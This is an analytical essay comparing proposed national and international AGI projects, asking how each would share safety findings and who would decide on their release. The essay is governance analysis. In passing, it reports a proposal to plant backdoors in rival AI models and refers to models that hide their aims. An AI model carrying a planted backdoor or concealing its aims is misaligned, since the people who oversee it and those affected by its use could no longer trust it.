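An incident channel is useless to a secret AGI project whose own rules keep every warning inside. Several people have designed such projects in some detail, for one government, a group of allies or most of the world. None of the leading designs settles all four questions that a complete design would: which safety findings leave the project, who receives them, who decides, and what happens when a finding also improves capability.

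### Designs for one country

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In its chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports that by May 2026 most of the technical forecasts it checked had come true or were on course, but the AI companies hadn't merged and democracies hadn't formed the coalition he wanted.

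Leopold Aschenbrenner sets out his secrecy rules in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Researchers would work in secure rooms under constant monitoring, and each would know only part of the work. He mainly wants to protect "algorithmic secrets", the technical discoveries that make AI training more effective. The chapter makes no exception for safety research. An alignment method that changes how a project trains its models would probably count as an algorithmic secret, so the project would tend to keep the most useful methods secret.

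Aschenbrenner's best historical example is a capability finding. In 1940 Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and reluctantly agreed not to publish. German physicists then got the measurement wrong, had no published result to check it against and chose heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their bomb project. The same reasoning works badly for safety findings. If a Chinese laboratory wrongly concluded that its model had no hidden aims, an American project that knew better and kept quiet would leave the mistake uncorrected in a system that could also harm Americans.

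Aschenbrenner relies on the American lead to deal with this danger. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a country two years ahead could use six months of its lead for safety, while one only two months ahead would have no margin. He calls hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win, so any help with safety would come after the most dangerous part of the race. If the lead were only two months, Chinese systems would be nearly as powerful as American ones. Sharing an alignment method would be most valuable then, but his plan doesn't provide for sharing at that stage.

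*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Harris and Harris take loss of control seriously and want alignment researchers to be able to reach the project's leaders without managers filtering what they say. They also suggest an official with some authority over risky deployments. Nearly all of this safety information would go up the chain of command.

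They are much vaguer about what would leave the project. They want the United States to commit to "as much transparency and oversight as we can", partly to win support from other countries, and to share the benefits of superintelligence with allies. But they also want to limit the information behind major decisions to a small group, to prevent leaks. An official who had to apply both principles would probably follow the one about leaks, because it is more specific and breaking it would put the official's career at greater risk.

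The Harrises report that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They recommend more spying on China's alignment research, so that the United States can prepare for a Chinese laboratory losing control of its AI. They also discuss planting backdoors in rival models, though they warn that this could cause a loss of control. The United States would therefore collect safety information from China without sharing its own. A Chinese laboratory that had read the report would have a very good reason to refuse any American alignment tool, since the tool might contain a backdoor.

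One of their findings weakens the case for silence. Everyone they asked agreed that a superintelligence project would use too much energy to hide from adversaries. If so, a vague safety warning couldn't reveal the project's existence to China, which would already know about it. Officials could still worry about revealing how far the project had got.

Hastings-Woodhouse gives the fullest account of how safety information would be passed on. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the White House that cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one in its first year. Researchers who disagreed with their managers on a technical matter could take the dispute to a three-person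 panel, where someone else would present their case to keep them anonymous.

The reports would go to a board, named officials in the executive branch, an audit team and a separate team that estimates risk. Congress would give the board power to block large training runs and internal uses of a model. Publication isn't among the board's main powers, and nobody else has the job of deciding which findings to publish. But the design does have three ways for information to get out:

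- If the project came under the Defense Department's inspector general, his reports to Congress would become public within 60 days, without any material that threatened national security.
- A separate project would develop ways to verify AI treaties. Its staff would need less strict clearances and could work with foreign teams.
- If the project paused because of a catastrophic risk, the United States would tell China, and ideally provide verifiable evidence of the capabilities that caused the alarm.

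The inspector general's reports come out only twice a year, so the public might not learn of an incident for about eight months. That delay would be acceptable for a lesson about management but far too long for a warning about a training technique.

The disclosure to China is the boldest idea in the national designs because it would deliberately release evidence of capabilities, to help convince China that the warning wasn't a trick. The danger is that Chinese leaders would take the evidence as proof that AGI was close and speed up their own work. Hastings-Woodhouse would combine the disclosure with talks on a non-proliferation treaty, but China would have the evidence before anyone knew whether the talks would succeed.

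### Designs for several countries

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international laboratory with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban large training runs everywhere else. *Taking control* (2023) also backs the plan and describes MAGIC as "the world's unified AGI safety project".

Hausenloy and colleagues want their proposed safety laboratory to vet its research thoroughly before sharing it with anyone else, "including those from signatory countries". Its scientists would work in separate compartments, face prison for revealing classified information and promise not to join similar projects after leaving.

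The reason for vetting is that a safer design could also be more powerful. MAGIC might, for example, learn to match an existing model's abilities with a much smaller black box, a network whose workings nobody understands. That would be safer because less of the system would be mysterious. But another developer could combine the technique with the largest black box available and get a far more capable system. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise the problem of mixed findings more clearly than the national designs do, but they don't specify who would do the vetting, what standard would apply or how a scientist could appeal.

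They admit that centralising and suppressing safety research could slow it down. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction, and cite the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio for the idea. Several laboratories would be more likely to catch mistakes, but only if they were allowed to see each other's work, and every exchange would give spies another opportunity. Bengio also co-wrote a newer plan for joint development, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which has 29 authors. Miotti later co-wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024), which proposes banning superintelligence for 20 years and creating an international laboratory under a treaty.

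Other proposals take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. According to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), Gary Marcus, an early advocate of a CERN for AI, argued that it would ensure that results were shared globally.

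Later proposals still use the CERN name but do not always keep the publication rule. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes several possible projects, including a "CERN for AI Safety" that would study how to understand and control AI systems. It does not specify how a CERN for AI would give others access to its model. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), the safety laboratory would get access to leading developers' models through agreements with them. Developers would surely attach conditions, as Anthropic did when METR examined its research, so the laboratory might be unable to publish its best evidence.

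*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) expresses hope for "open and secure sharing of insights between leading nations" but warns that joint safety research could spread dual-use technology, so it recommends restricting membership and protecting information carefully. These precautions are sensible but incompatible with CERN's rule. A laboratory that must make its results generally available would have to release findings that also help people build more powerful AI, unless it avoided producing them.

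### Forethought's draft treaty

The most detailed recent design is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work in progress that includes a draft treaty. The project would be structured like Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join. The organisation would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI, and members would need its permission to train any model using more than 10^27 operations.

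The draft treaty has no clause on publishing safety findings, but it makes the organisation the owner of all intellectual property from its work. Companies that might win the contract, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish a good deal of safety research today. Under the treaty, their engineers would presumably need the organisation's permission to publish anything they discovered on the project. The original Intelsat's 1971 operating agreement was more specific, setting out members' rights to use inventions and technical information from Intelsat's work.

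The United States could probably approve or block the publication of a safety finding alone. Votes depend on each country's share of the equity, and the United States would hold 52%, enough for the simple majority that most decisions need. Deploying a model, releasing its weights or passing intellectual property rights to a company would need two thirds, but publishing a safety finding isn't on the list of major decisions that require this.

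The rule for major decisions is meant to restrain American power, but applying it to publication would make warnings harder to release. The United States could still block a release, and other members could then block one too.

The two-thirds rule may not restrain the United States either. Companies can buy equity but get no votes. If they bought all of the 23% available to non-founders and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the vote, just over two thirds. Forethought's summary of the plan closes this gap by also requiring two thirds of the founding members to agree, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

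### Restricting the research itself

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft written for MIRI, the alignment nonprofit. It would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and restrict "dangerous AI research", while allowing current, safe uses of AI to continue.

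A research ban moves the problem of mixed findings to an earlier stage. Someone has to decide whether to allow an experiment at all, rather than whether to release a discovery after it is made, as under the other designs. Interpretability research would be a hard case, since it can serve both safety and capability.

An effective ban on large training runs would make sharing findings safer, since a state that learned something useful about capabilities couldn't legally use it in such a run. But this benefit depends on detecting violations, because a country that trained in secret could read everyone else's findings and publish none of its own.

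### The rules compared

The table covers the designs for AGI projects and for a CERN-style safety laboratory.

| Design | Which safety findings leave | Who receives them | Who decides | When safety and capability mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Not specified | Close allies, who would coordinate on safety | Not specified | Kept secret in practice, as safety research gets no exception |
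| Harris and Harris | Not specified, beyond a promise of transparency | Not specified | Not specified | Not addressed |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Redacted audit reports, verification methods, news of a pause | Congress and the public; foreign verification teams; China | No general rule | Audit reports redacted; capability evidence shown to China in a pause |
| MAGIC | Research that passes vetting | Other researchers, with no automatic right for members | Unnamed vetters | Vetting, with no stated standard |
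| CERN for AI safety | Insights from joint research | Leading nations, or everyone in the most open version | Not specified | Restricted membership and tight security |
| Forethought | Not specified | Not specified | The United States, by default | Not addressed |

The table has gaps partly because these proposals were meant to show that a project could be secure, legitimate or politically possible, and publication rules may have seemed like a detail for later. But the proposals do specify other details, including vetting procedures for staff, shares of equity and the location of data centres. A government that used one of them as a template would have detailed rules for keeping secrets but almost none for releasing them.

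### Products or knowledge

The designs differ in what members would receive. Members of a CERN for AI safety would get knowledge. Members of MAGIC would first get products such as medical discoveries, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect countries to join even without access to its internal research. Forethought's design would give members profits, votes and the right to buy advanced chips. Its founding members would each hold part of the encrypted model weights, but none could use the weights alone.

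Several designers thus seem more willing to share what AI produces than what the project learns about controlling it. A reasonable argument for this is that if everyone outside the project has promised not to build advanced AI, they have little use for an alignment method and much more use for a cure for a disease.

The argument depends on the ban working and on models below the limit being safe. MAGIC's suggested limit was 10^24 operations, while Forethought would let countries train with up to 10^27, a thousand times as many, without permission. Models just under the higher limit could be very capable, especially as training methods improve. Their developers would still need to know if a common technique made models hide their aims.

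Products aren't always safe to share either. *Situational Awareness* models its offer to other countries on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Access to a powerful AI model could similarly help a country, for example by letting it train its own model on the answers. Some safety findings would probably help it less than that access would.

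### What outsiders would get

Under Forethought's proposal, non-member countries that stay under the training limit and don't attack members would get a share of the profits, paid access to some models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that break the rules would lose all this and be shut out of AI-related trade.

Limiting a treaty's benefits to countries in good standing is a sensible way to discourage cheating, but it would be a bad way to distribute safety warnings. The countries in bad standing would be the ones running large training runs without permission, so they would be the most likely to lose control of a dangerous system. A treaty could cut them off from chips and profits and still send them urgent warnings. Risk compensation is a serious objection to sending a method that makes a rogue project work better, but a much weaker objection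 to sending a warning that gives the project a reason to stop.

### Whether a consortium would keep secrets better

Forethought lists a greater risk of leaks as a drawback of an international project, since more members could leak a secret. If each of the project's nine founding members independently had a 5% chance of leaking a particular secret in a given year, the chance that at least one of them leaked it that year would be 37%.

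A consortium can find it harder than a single state to release information deliberately. Allies that share intelligence usually agree not to pass it on without the supplier's consent. If a warning drew on secrets from three members, and each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing to release it, all three would agree only about half the time.

Aschenbrenner proposes the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943 between Britain and the United States as a model for a democratic AI alliance. Under that agreement, neither country could tell anyone else about the atomic bomb project without the other's consent. Yet Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. His leak counts against the claim by Hausenloy and colleagues that the Manhattan Project proves 130,000 people can keep a secret.

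The veto didn't always prevent openness. American officials consulted Britain before publishing Smyth's account of the project in August 1945, and Britain agreed. But membership didn't guarantee access. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, including work British scientists had contributed to. A junior partner in an AGI consortium might likewise lose its right to safety findings if it lost the leading country's goodwill.

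Outsiders may find a warning from several governments easier to believe than one from a single state. Germany and Japan would have less reason than the United States to invent a danger to slow China down, so their support could make a warning more credible, at least if they had examined the evidence themselves. Forethought's treaty could make use of this by reversing its voting rule for urgent warnings, so that the project would send them unless six of the nine founding members objected. The United States might accept this rule for a bare statement that a danger exists, but it would probably insist on a veto over the technical details.
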